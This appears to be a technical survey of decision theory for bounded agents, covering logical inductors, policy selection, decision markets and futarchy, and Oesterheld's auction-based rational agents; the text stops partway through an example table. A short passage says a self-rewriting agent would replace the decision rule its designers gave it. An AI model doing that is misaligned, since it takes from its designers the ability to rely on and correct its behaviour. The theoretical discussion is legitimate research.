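Dai's first version chose the action for each situation separately. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, show how this can go wrong. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than 2/3 likely to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one. Dai's second version avoids this problem by comparing whole policies.

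Garrabrant's problem is a counterfactual mugging for logical inductors. Each day the agent takes $5 or $10, and a bit bₙ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit before it acts. A much more powerful predictor doesn't know the bit yet, but can tell what the agent would do in either case. Let qₙ be the predictor's probability that the agent takes $5 if the bit is 0. The agent's total in dollars is

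Aₙ + bₙ × 100 × qₙ.

There are four possible policies:

| Takes if the bit is 0 | Takes if the bit is 1 | Total if 0 | Total if 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $10 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| $5 | $5 | $5 | $105 | $55.00 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10.00 |
| $10 | $5 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

A logical-inductor agent learns to take $10 almost every day, even if it explores. When the bit is 1, its action doesn't affect what it would have done if the bit were 0. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus to earn. Taking $10 earns $5 more in both cases, so the agent averages about $10 instead of $57.50.

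This predictor also foresees exploratory choices, so the agent's mistake differs from the one it made in Newcomb's problem. If the agent had to act before learning the bit, it would learn to take the $5, because doing so brings $55 on average.

Garrabrant thinks such problems are common. People who want to be able to keep a secret may have to be evasive even when they have nothing to hide, because being evasive only when they had something to hide would give them away. Much of poker works like this. If the agent can rewrite itself, then before learning the bit it would want to replace its decision rule with one that takes $5 when the bit is 0, so its designers couldn't rely on it to keep the rule they gave it.

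### Why a logical inductor has no prior to return to

A Bayesian agent's present beliefs are its prior conditioned on what it has observed, so it can always consult that prior. A logical inductor changes its prices as it computes more, in ways that needn't correspond to conditioning on anything. Its earliest prices are the nearest thing it has to a prior, but Demski and colleagues call this prior "terrible", and the logical induction criterion allows those prices to be almost anything.

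The inputs to a policy are also hard to specify. What a bounded agent knows depends on both what it has seen and how far it has thought, so a policy would have to assign an action to every complete list of prices the agent might arrive at. But an inductor prices only finitely many sentences on any day, and a sentence stating all of those prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced, so that sentence has no price itself.

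*Universal Inductors* suggests starting an inductor with no axioms and adding theorems only by conditioning on them, which would give the agent an earlier state to consult. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* reports that this doesn't work. The earlier state is uncertain about which logical theory is true, but the agent needs a state that is uncertain about the results of computations.

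*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* examines whether a solution to Garrabrant's first obstacle would also solve the second. It offers a substitute for updatelessness, but the substitute requires a trustworthy account of what the agent would have earned with a different strategy.

### Testing strategies in a model of the problem

*Asymptotic decision theory* tries to supply such an account by giving the agent models of its decision problem. Each model, called an *embedder*, is a function that takes a strategy and returns the utility that an agent with that strategy would get. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) describes it, the agent has a finite list of embedders and a finite list of strategies, and each day it does the following:

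1. It puts itself into each embedder and compares the utility it expects there with the utility it expects in reality. It discards embedders for which the gap is larger than a tolerance that shrinks over time.
2. For each remaining embedder, it finds the strategy with the highest expected utility.
3. It picks the embedder that promises the most and uses the best strategy for it.

If the embedder overestimates the agent's rewards, the real rewards fall short and the embedder eventually fails the first step. A wealthy trader can't keep a good strategy underrated forever either, because the agent can learn what an embedder returns for a strategy by running the embedder, even if it never uses the strategy. The agent therefore doesn't need to explore.

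The theory's main success is on *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The predictor can still predict what the agent usually does, but the agent can calculate the prediction before it chooses. An ordinary logical-inductor agent therefore learns to two-box, as LIEDT did, and gets $1,000 instead of $1 million.

In the correct embedder, a strategy determines both what the agent does and what the predictor expects. "Always one-box" returns $1 million and "always two-box" returns $1,000, so the agent one-boxes. The predictor foresees this and fills the box. The agent's payoff therefore matches the embedder's estimate, and the agent keeps using that embedder.

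An agent using asymptotic decision theory still doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging. The theory also requires a finite list of embedders. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock, and for every number n there is an embedder in which the button gives n shocks and then a reward forever. However many shocks the agent has had, there is an embedder that fits them all and in which the next press brings the reward, so the agent keeps pressing.

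### A crash in the game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose each gets 0 if they crash, a driver who swerves gets 5, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10.

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* (2017) argued that an agent using asymptotic decision theory would crash into a copy of itself. In one possible embedder, the other driver knows the agent's strategy and responds to it. Going straight then looks best, because the other driver would swerve. The copy reasons the same way, so both go straight.

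*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* found a mistake in this argument. If the two drivers kept crashing, the embedder would still predict that the other driver swerves, so it would fail the test against reality and the agent would stop using it.

However, the theory fails with a different pair of embedders. The first gives the strategy under consideration to both drivers. The second gives it only to the agent and assumes the other driver is the real agent. If the strategy is the agent itself, the two embedders give the same result, which matches reality, so both pass the test.

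In the first embedder, the best strategy is to swerve with a probability of 75%, which is worth

0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0.75 × 10 = 5.625.

But if the other driver swerves 75% of the time, going straight is worth 7.5 under the second embedder, so the agent switches to that embedder and goes straight. If it always did this, its best option under the second embedder would be swerving, worth 5, and it would switch back. With these payoffs, it ends up using the second embedder on a quarter of days, the frequency at which both embedders give an estimate of 5.625. The copy also uses the second embedder on those days, so they crash. The agent averages about 4.2, less than the 5 it would get by always swerving.

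The original paper on the theory included a theorem that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list. The 2018 post shows that this is false, even without deception or malice. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 for making the same move as its opponent, who always chooses left or right with the same probabilities as the agent. "Always left" and "always right" both get 1. The original theory mixes tied strategies equally, so the two players choose at random and match only half the time. The proof assumed that strategies with the same expected utility were interchangeable, although they may recommend different actions.

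A harder counterexample comes from a problem by a writer called drnickbone. The agent must take one of two boxes, and a predictor puts $1,000 in the one it expects this particular agent to leave. One box is also shiny, which adds $10 to its value. The agent can calculate afterwards what each box would have paid, and it always finds that the other was better. It takes the shiny box 50.5% of the time and earns an average of $5.05. Always taking the same box, shiny or not, would have earned an average of $505.

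Under the original definition, this problem is fair because everyone who takes the same box gets the same amount. If the predictor instead targeted whoever was choosing, nobody would get more than $10.

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) repairs the theory for some problems by adding a second test. An embedder's value for an action must match its value for the agent itself, given that the agent takes that action. In the game of chicken, the second embedder fails this test because it assigns a value of 5.625 to going straight, but the agent gets 0 on the days when it relies on that value.

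A wealthy trader could distort the conditional expectations used in the new test for an embedder the agent never uses, so the test multiplies each gap by the probability that the agent uses that embedder. The post proves that the agent's average regret relative to choosing the best strategy in the correct embedder then falls to zero. The proof assumes that the correct embedder is on the list and passes both tests, and that the agent's forecasts of certain utilities are accurate on average.

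### Letting earlier beliefs choose the policy

Another approach keeps conditional expectations but takes them from an earlier day. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) started from a weakness of ordinary exploration in Newcomb's problem, where an agent that explores by surprise doesn't learn what happens when others expect its action. But if the agent's own inductor can predict when the agent will explore, its estimates for the actions the agent won't take become unreliable again.

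The post's solution is to explore in a way that looks random to an inductor that has run for less time. That inductor can't predict the exploration, but others who compute for longer can.

Exploring single actions in this way would still mislead the agent in the prisoner's dilemma, where predictable cooperation gives the other player a reason to defect. In the post, the agent therefore explores policies. For example, it might cooperate with a probability slightly higher than its estimate that the other player will cooperate. A player who predicts this policy has a reason to cooperate. A shrewder player might still defect, to teach the agent to adopt a more generous policy.

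Choosing policies was not a new idea. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had called it one of two recent insights that pointed towards promising research. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski applied it to logical inductors. Let f(n) be a number that grows with n but more slowly, such as √n. On day n, the agent decides in two steps:

1. It uses the prices of day f(n) to find the policy π with the highest value of E_f(n)(Uₙ | the agent adopts π).
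2. It computes the prices of day n and takes the action that π prescribes for them.

If f(n) is √n, the agent uses its beliefs from day 100 to choose its policy for day 10,000. A policy is a program that takes the later prices as input, so the agent can still use what it learns in between. For example, the policy might be to take whichever action has the highest expected utility on day 10,000.

The list of available policies grows over time so that it eventually includes the best one. Demski makes it grow slowly. If it grew quickly, the agent would have accurate estimates for only a few policies and would tend to choose one it overrated.

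In the choice between $5 and $10, the agent explores both policies and learns to take $10. The method also makes it refuse to pay in XOR blackmail, though it probably fails at Troll Bridge.

In counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, replaces the coin toss. If this is too hard to work out by day f(n), the policy of paying has an expected value of $45, and the agent adopts it. By day n, the agent may have computed the digit and know that it has lost, but it pays anyway. In Garrabrant's problem, the agent can likewise adopt the policy worth $57.50 if day f(n) comes before it learns the bit.

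In Agent Simulates Predictor, f(n) must be small enough for the predictor to compute the prices on day f(n) and see which policy the agent will choose. On that day, the agent doesn't yet know what the predictor will do and expects it to respond to the policy, so the agent chooses to one-box.

The agent can even take advantage of a predictor with a fixed threshold. If the predictor fills the opaque box whenever the predicted probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the best policy is to one-box slightly more than 95% of the time. The agent then takes both boxes nearly 5% of the time and averages almost $1,000,050.

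Demski concludes that there may be no single correct account of what each action would lead to. An agent gets a different account at each stage of its thinking, and some stages are more useful than others.

### How early is early enough?

The method leaves the choice of f open, which is why Demski calls it "a dirty trick". If f(n) is the base-10 logarithm of n, the agent chooses its policy for day 10,000 using its beliefs from day 4, and a logical inductor's beliefs on day 4 can be wildly wrong. If f(n) is close to n, the agent may already know the digit of pi when it chooses its policy, in which case it won't pay.

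A slower f lets the agent pay for logical coins that are easier to compute, but the agent's policies also take longer to become sensible. An agent that chooses early enough to be uncertain about an easy fact still takes many absurd possibilities seriously. Demski considers this a real trade-off rather than a flaw of policy selection.

In some cases, an agent may have no suitable time to choose a policy. Suppose someone builds an agent to plant flowers, gives it an unrelated goal, and runs it only after checking that it will plant them. Planting is a nuisance to the agent, but it would rather plant flowers than not exist. Before it knows whether anyone will run it, it should adopt a policy of planting. But if it starts out with axioms about itself or data from its sensors, it can infer that it exists before it chooses any policy.

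In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the researcher Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use the prices of day f(f(n)) to decide how to use those of day f(n). The agent would then be basing that decision on even less reliable beliefs.

A logical inductor has an advantage here over an agent that relies on proofs, according to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*. Suppose the proof-based agent reasons in ordinary arithmetic, while the predictor also assumes that arithmetic is consistent. After a short search, the agent can prove that if it one-boxes now, the predictor will find a proof of this and fill the box. But to know that stopping now is better than thinking for longer, it must also prove that the predictor makes no mistakes. By the time it can do that, its reasoning is probably too complicated for the predictor to prove what it will choose. A logical inductor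 can learn from experience to trust the predictor's stronger system, so at some point it quite likely knows enough while still being predictable.

Demski and colleagues suggest that an ideal updateless agent would often act as if it had updated, so that its bad early beliefs would do less harm. It should learn from evidence exactly when the predictor takes that evidence into account. In their example, the predictor tosses a coin of unknown bias several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. If the $100 depends on what the agent would do after seeing these same demonstrations, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the $100 depends on the agent's average behaviour over all the demonstrations it might have seen, it should ignore them and pay.

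### A race to decide first

By 2019 Demski had become more doubtful. A logical inductor's early beliefs are not guaranteed to reflect their own unreliability. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, points out that if they did, they would do little harm, because the agent would choose to wait.

The larger problem arises when several agents choose policies early. In the game of chicken, a driver who commits to going straight can force an opponent who responds to the commitment to swerve. If both drivers reason this way, each wants to commit before learning what the other will do, which Demski describes as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". A policy is also harder to choose than a single action, and the race leaves less time to choose it.

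Players usually reach a good arrangement by learning about each other over many rounds, real or imagined. Agents that commit early give up this opportunity, and they have no reason to expect that others are ignorant of the same things. Demski still thought that an agent should choose its policy as if it hadn't made its observations, but no longer thought it should choose as if it hadn't done its calculations. He was uncomfortable with treating observations and calculations so differently, and suggested that an agent might instead learn when to act as if it hadn't updated.

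*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues that no agent can have all the benefits of both learning and committing. An agent that lets its choices depend on the trillionth digit of pi loses $45 in counterfactual mugging, but may do better in other situations. If it knew that its only other use for the digit was a quiz question, it could commit to computing the answer during the quiz and forgetting it afterwards, but usually an agent can't foresee where a fact will be useful or harmful.

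If an agent learns everything first and then decides which facts to use, that decision may depend on what it has learned, in which case it has already lost the advantage of committing in advance. If the decision doesn't depend on what it has learned, the agent is still relying on its earlier beliefs. Soto therefore treats what to update on as a free parameter, which each agent will set according to its prior.

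Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier decision theory had prompted Dai's, objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self still has to decide which future actions should depend on which information, and may decide badly. Agents with different priors may also make incompatible commitments, as when two drivers each expect the other to give way.

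Another commenter proposed Demski's rule, under which agents update on their calculations but not on their observations. This would remove the incentive to stop thinking. The commenter accepted that such an agent would lose money in counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, but doubted that this situation would come up often. Soto answered that bargaining can create equivalent situations, and that other agents might not follow the same rule if they could gain by breaking it.

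### Attempts to build a better prior

One line of research changes the agent's beliefs so that it has a proper prior. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished construction by Eisenstat called Bayesian Logical Induction. It leaves a logical inductor's prices almost unchanged for the sentences that traders trade, and sets the prices of much longer sentences, including those that state all the inductor's prices on a later day. Each day's change in prices then becomes an ordinary Bayesian update on the new prices, which gives policies a definite observation to depend on.

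These rules still allow absurd beliefs. For example, the inductor could be certain that its prices will never change, and so give zero probability to every change that does occur. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further conditions would make updateless decision theory work for bounded agents, but they haven't proved it.

*Infra-Bayesianism* replaces the single prior with a set of probability distributions and judges each policy by how well it does under the distribution that is worst for it. Kosoy, who helped develop it, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it solves both Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. The agent that Aryal and colleagues tested works this way. In each round it calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list, draws an action from the best policy, and updates its beliefs based on the result.

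Even with a good prior, comparing every policy would take far too long. With two possible observations and two actions per round, an agent has about 10³⁰⁸ policies for ten rounds. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) also notes that for every policy there is an environment that rewards that policy and punishes all others. No method could learn to do well in all of these environments, so *UDT1.01* proposes considering only environments in which an agent can learn who is predicting it and which commitments benefit it.

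The agent would estimate the value of one action at a time instead of searching through whole policies. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* divides this value into the action's effects on the future, on predictions already made, and on what happens in situations the agent isn't in. A fourth part corrects for mistakes that the agent's earlier self expected its later self to make. Diffractor planned to present the algorithm in the eighth of ten posts, but the series page lists only the first five.

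## Conditional markets used to make decisions

An institution can follow market prices much as a logical-inductor agent does. People bet on how each option would turn out, and the institution adopts the option with the best price and refunds the bets on the others. The economist Robin Hanson, who calls these decision markets, first posted the idea in April 1996, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026). The traders here are people with interests of their own, and the institution often has only one decision to make, so it can't wait for errors to disappear in the long run.

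*Futarchy* is Hanson's proposal for governing a country this way. Voters and their representatives would define a measure of national welfare. Traders would bet on what that measure would be if a proposed policy passed and if it failed, and the policy would pass if market prices implied that it would raise welfare. Hanson's essay *Futarchy* cites the good record of betting markets, which beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. Those bets could all be settled once the actual sales were known, but in a decision market nobody finds out what the rejected options would have done.

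### Profiting from a good option's rejection

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager who must hire one of two developers, A and B. Contracts on each developer pay $1 if that developer finishes a project on time, and the manager refunds the contracts on the developer who isn't hired. Contracts on A cost 60 cents and those on B cost 80 cents. An expert agrees with the market price for B but thinks A has a 70% chance of finishing on time.

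Contracts on A are therefore underpriced, but they pay nothing unless the manager hires A, and B's price is higher. So the expert buys contracts on A and sells contracts on B until B's price falls below A's. The manager then hires A and refunds the bets on B, so the expert loses no money by pushing down B's price. The expert expects to make up to 10 cents on each contract on A, and the manager gets a developer with a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of an 80% chance.

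Garrabrant's wealthy trader also kept a good option's price down with bets that were never settled, but it made no money from them, whereas the trader here has a motive. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010 and proved that if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no ordinary rule for scoring forecasts makes honesty the best choice for every trader.

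An expert with bad news has a similar reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen et al., 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The latest forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to report agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is 1/3.

The company pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. It uses the *quadratic score*, which gives a forecast p of profit

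Under the quadratic scoring rule, a forecast that gives probability p to a profit scores 2p − p² − (1 − p)² if there is a profit, and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if there is a loss.

An expert who believes the chance of a profit is q expects to gain 2(q − p)² by changing the forecast from p to q, but only if the company makes that investment. If the expert is honest about both investments, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because they did not improve the wind forecast. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9.

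### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honest forecasts strictly more profitable than any others if and only if every option always has some chance of being chosen. To see why this is necessary, suppose a company is certain to reject solar power. Two experts who disagree only about solar then expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report their own belief.

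To see why a small chance is enough, let d(a) be the probability that the company takes option a. Whichever option it takes, it calculates the ordinary score for that option's forecast and divides it by d(a). The expert's expected payment is the sum over all options of

d(a) × (1/d(a)) × (expected score of the forecast for a).

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the expected scores for all the options. The expert expects to earn as much as if the company tried every option and scored every forecast, and an honest forecast maximises each expected score. The expert also has no reason to influence the decision, because changing d(a) doesn't change the expected payment.

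Suppose the company now chooses solar 5% of the time when wind looks better. If it chooses solar, it pays the expert twenty times the usual amount, so the expert still expects to earn 2/9 (about 0.22) for correcting the solar forecast. The expert would now expect to lose 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32 on the wind forecast by claiming that wind is worthless. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions least likely to be graded unless those questions count for more.

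Forced exploration helped the logical-inductor agent without such scaling because a trader could repeat a small bet on a rare action forever. A market for a single decision has no later bets, so a larger payment has to make up for the small chance that the bet counts.

Scaling makes the largest possible payment much bigger without raising the average payment. Suppose one point of the quadratic score is worth $1,000 and the forecasts start at 50%. A perfect forecast then earns up to $500 before scaling, but up to $10,000 for an option chosen 5% of the time and $500,000 for one chosen 0.1% of the time. A decision maker with ten options and $10,000 to spend must give each option at least a 5% chance, which leaves the best-looking one with at most 55%. At a 5% chance, experts whose forecasts turn out badly also owe twenty times as much.

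*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to give people who trade contracts the same expected payoffs as people who report forecasts. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) adds a form of insurance that passes the risk of a huge payment to a third party.

Money doesn't solve the problem of credibility. The manager must be willing to hire the worse developer if the draw goes that way, and Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe the manager would do it. If traders expect the manager to ignore an unwelcome draw, they again have a reason to lie. The theorem also considers each forecast by itself. A trader who can make several forecasts may still gain by misleading other traders and correcting their mistakes later.

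### Paying for a recommendation instead

A decision maker who won't randomise can ask for less information. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends one option and predicts only that option's result. The decision maker always follows the recommendation and pays the expert according to the prediction and the outcome.

An expert paid only for accuracy can do better by recommending a bad option. Suppose the best option leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, and another option is certain to fail. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast earns an average of 1/10 for the best option and 1 for the other, so the expert recommends the option that is certain to fail.

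The solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the result. Suppose the manager offers shares that each pay $1 if the project finishes on time, with the first costing 1 cent, the second 2 cents and so on. An expert who recommends B, which has an 80% chance of success, buys 80 shares for $32.40 and expects to collect $64, a profit of $31.60. Recommending A, which has a 70% chance, would give an expected profit of only $24.15. The expert therefore recommends B, and the manager can tell from the number of shares bought how likely the expert thinks B is to succeed.

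The manager learns nothing about A except that the expert doesn't think it is better than the recommended option. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that even for the recommended option, a scheme that secures good recommendations can strictly reward honesty only about expected utility, not about how widely the results might vary or how likely a particular disaster is.

With several experts, such a scheme must generally also forbid short-selling (betting that the project will do badly), because an expert who profits if the project fails has a reason to recommend it. This rule would have stopped Garrabrant's wealthy trader. But the scheme can't pay experts according to how much they change the decision maker's mind, as a prediction market does, so an expert with nothing useful to add may expect to be paid as much as one whose evidence changes the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest basing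 payments on how much the decision maker would have paid in advance for each expert's information.

### Causes or correlations

Even if every trader is honest, a conditional price may not show what an option would cause. In July 2026, Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) used betting prices to estimate how the candidate Platner was affecting the Democrats' chance of winning an election. The chance of a Democratic win is

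P(drops out) × P(win | drops out) + P(stays) × P(win | stays).

If news raises the chance that he drops out by 10 percentage points and the party's chance of winning by 1 point, the party's chance of winning is 10 points higher if he drops out than if he stays. The post estimated that he hurt the party's chances by about this much, compared with an unknown replacement. As the post acknowledges, the calculation assumes that the news didn't change the party's prospects in other ways. A scandal might make a candidate both more likely to drop out and less likely to win if he stays. The post recommends trading the two conditional probabilities directly, as Hanson proposes.

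The blogger Dynomight argues that direct trading leaves a deeper problem, which is that a conditional price can reflect what a decision would reveal as well as what it would cause. Anders_H made the general point in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. Dynomight compared conditional markets to observational studies in a 2022 post, *Prediction market does not imply causation*, and returned to the problem in 2025 in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Suppose that firing Elon Musk would slightly raise Tesla's share price, but traders have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates him and would wreck the company to hurt him. If the chair fired Musk, this would suggest that the rumour was true. The share price conditional on firing him would therefore be low, even though firing him would raise the price.

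An evidential agent makes the same mistake in the smoking lesion problem. Caspar Oesterheld had argued in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson traces the problem to decision-makers who know something the prices don't reflect. In a simplified version of his example, a board knows whether the coming year will be good or bad for its company, while traders know only that a bad year has a 75% chance.

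| | Share price if the board fires the CEO | Share price if it keeps the CEO |
|---|---|---|
| Bad year (75%) | $60 | $50 |
| Good year (25%) | $80 | $90 |
| Average | $65 | $60 |

Given what the traders know, firing the CEO is better by $5. But the board will fire the CEO only if the year will be bad. Traders therefore price the shares at $60 if the board fires the CEO and $90 if it doesn't, which makes keeping the CEO look far better. Hanson designed his example as a worst case and thinks reversals like this are rare.

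His remedies are to let insiders trade, so that the prices reflect what they know, or to let the market make the decision. The decider should also announce exactly when the decision will happen. Another remedy is to roll two dice and, on a double one, toss a coin to decide. The prices of bets that count only after a double one then estimate what each option would cause, because the board's information plays no part in the choice. With two options, each has a 1 in 72 chance of being chosen this way.

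Hanson also suggests a less demanding version, in which a futarchy randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have made. A commenter asked whether traders would need to bet specifically on the random rejections. The example suggests they would. If the board kept the CEO in 5% of the cases where it meant to fire them, the price conditional on keeping the CEO would fall only from $90 to about $85. Bets on the random cases alone would give a price of $50, which is correct for a bad year.

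### Two coins

Dynomight argues that letting the market decide isn't enough. Suppose a market chooses which of two coins to toss, and contracts on the chosen coin pay $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. If traders expect to learn which way B lands before the market closes, a contract on B is a bargain at almost any price below $1. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the market will choose it and the contract will pay. If B always lands tails, the market will choose A and refund contracts on B.

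*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market in 2025 on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. Traders kept coin B's price far above coin A's, as Dynomight had predicted, until Bailey revealed the nature of B a day before closing. By the close, the prices were accurate. The trial confirmed the bias in early prices, but didn't show a market making a bad decision.

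Dynomight then proposed a version that would. Each day, a random number from 1 to 30 settles what happens. On a 1, the market closes at once, and on a 2, everyone learns the nature of coin B. Closing and learning are equally likely to come first. If traders only want to break even on average, the price U of a contract on B satisfies

½ × (0.59 − U) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0,

which gives about 74 cents. If the market closes first, it tosses B, although A was more likely to land heads. The loss here is only one percentage point, but by the same calculation the market would prefer B even if it had only a 43% chance of being the coin that always lands heads.

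Hanson accepted in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices would be badly biased in both cases. He blamed new information that arrives after traders set prices but before the decision. To avoid this, he would hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. Waiting to learn about coin B gives a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 83.6% chance of heads, so "wait" would have the highest price in a good market.

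This works for public news that arrives at a known time. Information that traders reveal through their own bets is harder to handle, because for early traders, later bets are also news that arrives before the decision. Dynomight considers this the normal case, since markets exist to combine what different people know. Hanson's answer is to use prices from a short, announced period and to pay more for information just before it.

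A commenter on Dynomight's post argued that the bias disappears when a trade would change the decision. Suppose you accidentally push the price of a contract on a doubtful coin above the level at which the market will toss it. You can't take the high price as a sign that somebody knows the coin is good, so you should sell. Only someone who believes in an option should be willing to push it into first place. Dynomight agreed that a trader who knows they are the last to bet has a reason to be honest, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second. Trading last also doesn't seem to ensure honesty if the trader can bet on both options. The expert in the hiring example could trade last and still gain by pushing down B's price.

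Dynomight also proved that no payment rule can make traders always bid their true beliefs if it refunds every bet when the price ends below some threshold. Traders whose beliefs differ only about what would happen in the refunded cases will make the same bids. Chen and colleagues require every option to have a chance of being chosen for much the same reason. Another commenter replied that a decision maker doesn't need accurate prices for every option, as long as the best one has the highest price.

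A rich trader who wants a bad option to win could prevent even that because, as the first commenter noted, they can hold down the price of a better option without losing money, just as Garrabrant's trader did. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes related attacks on markets that adopt a proposal if traders expect it to raise the value of a digital token. A proposer can push the price conditional on the proposal passing above the price conditional on it failing, even if the proposal doesn't add that much value. The post concludes that such a system can't yet run safely without people to review the proposals.

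## Testing decision rules instead of beliefs

A decision market takes bets on every option but can settle only the bets on the option it adopts. An auction for the right to decide avoids this problem. Each bidder recommends an action and promises a reward, and the agent follows the highest bidder. That bidder pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so it loses money if it promised too much. Oesterheld and colleagues built a theory of rational choice around such an auction. Their standard applies directly to an agent's choices and never refers to what an untaken action would have brought.

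### An offer that defeats an omniscient agent

In each round t, the agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. Most research on learning from rewards assumes that the other options also had rewards, which the agent didn't see. Oesterheld and colleagues leave these rewards undefined, because defining them leads to a contradiction in some problems.

Their example is the *simplified adversarial offer*, which reduces Oesterheld and Conitzer's sale of two boxes to a single choice. The safe option pays 1/2. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this problem, and 0 if it chooses the risky one.

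No deterministic agent can know every logical fact, including what its program will do, and always take the better option. If it knew that it would choose the safe option, it would also know that the risky one yields 1, and would choose that instead. If it knew that it would choose the risky option, it would also know that this yields 0, and would choose the safe one. In both cases it would choose the option it knew it wouldn't choose, which is a contradiction.

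The reward of 1 causes the contradiction, but no deterministic agent can receive it. If only the rewards of options the agent takes are counted, the problem is simple, because the safe option always gives 1/2 and the risky option gives 0.

### Promises and records

In each round, an *estimating agent* produces a choice and an estimate eₜ of its reward. A *hypothesis* (here called a "rule") is a decision rule that likewise outputs a recommended option and a promised reward. The theory evaluates an agent against a fixed set of rules, such as all programs that run within some time limit.

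The first requirement is *no overestimation*. The agent's average overestimate after T rounds is

[(e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (e_T − r_T)] / T,

and in the limit this must not be above zero. By itself, the requirement doesn't constrain choices at all, since an agent can take the worst option every day and estimate its reward correctly.

The second requirement is *coverage*. An agent *rejects* a rule in any round where the rule promises more than the agent's own estimate. A *test set* for the rule is a set of rounds in which the agent did what the rule recommended. The rule's *record* is the sum, over the tests so far, of

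reward received − reward promised.

The agent covers a rule if it rejects the rule only finitely often, or if the rule's record at the times of rejection falls without limit. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* (BRIA) doesn't overestimate and covers every rule in the set.

If a rule predicts a reward of 0.9 but earns 0.5, its record falls by 0.4 on each test, so an agent that keeps testing it may keep rejecting it. If a rule always earns at least what it predicts, its record never falls, and the agent must eventually stop rejecting it. An agent that expects a reward of 1 can ignore an accurate rule that predicts 0.5, because following it would be no improvement.

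Following whichever rule has brought the highest average reward fails when the agent tests different rules in different circumstances, as Oesterheld and colleagues show. Suppose the agent chooses its reward each day, either 0.2 or 0.4 on odd days and either 0.6 or 0.9 on even days. One rule always takes the larger number. The other takes the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the first rule on odd days and the second on even days, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, and the worse rule looks better. Promises remove this bias. If the first rule carries a promise of 0.9 on even days, the agent must try it on some of those days or accept the promise.

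### An auction that produces such an agent

To build a BRIA, Oesterheld and colleagues give each rule an account of virtual money. A rule bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder and takes the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every rule also receives a small allowance each round, so a rule that has lost its money can eventually bid again.

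Suppose the choice is between $5 and $10, which give rewards of 0.5 and 1. Rule A takes $5 and promises 0.9, rule B takes $10 and promises 0.8, and rule C takes $5 and promises 0.5. Each rule starts with nothing and receives 1/n before the auction on day n.

| Day | A's bid | B's bid | Agent takes | Reward | A's wealth afterwards | B's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | $5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
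| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | $5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | $5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.80 | $5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | $10 | 1 | 0.70 | 2.48 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.80 | $5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.65 |

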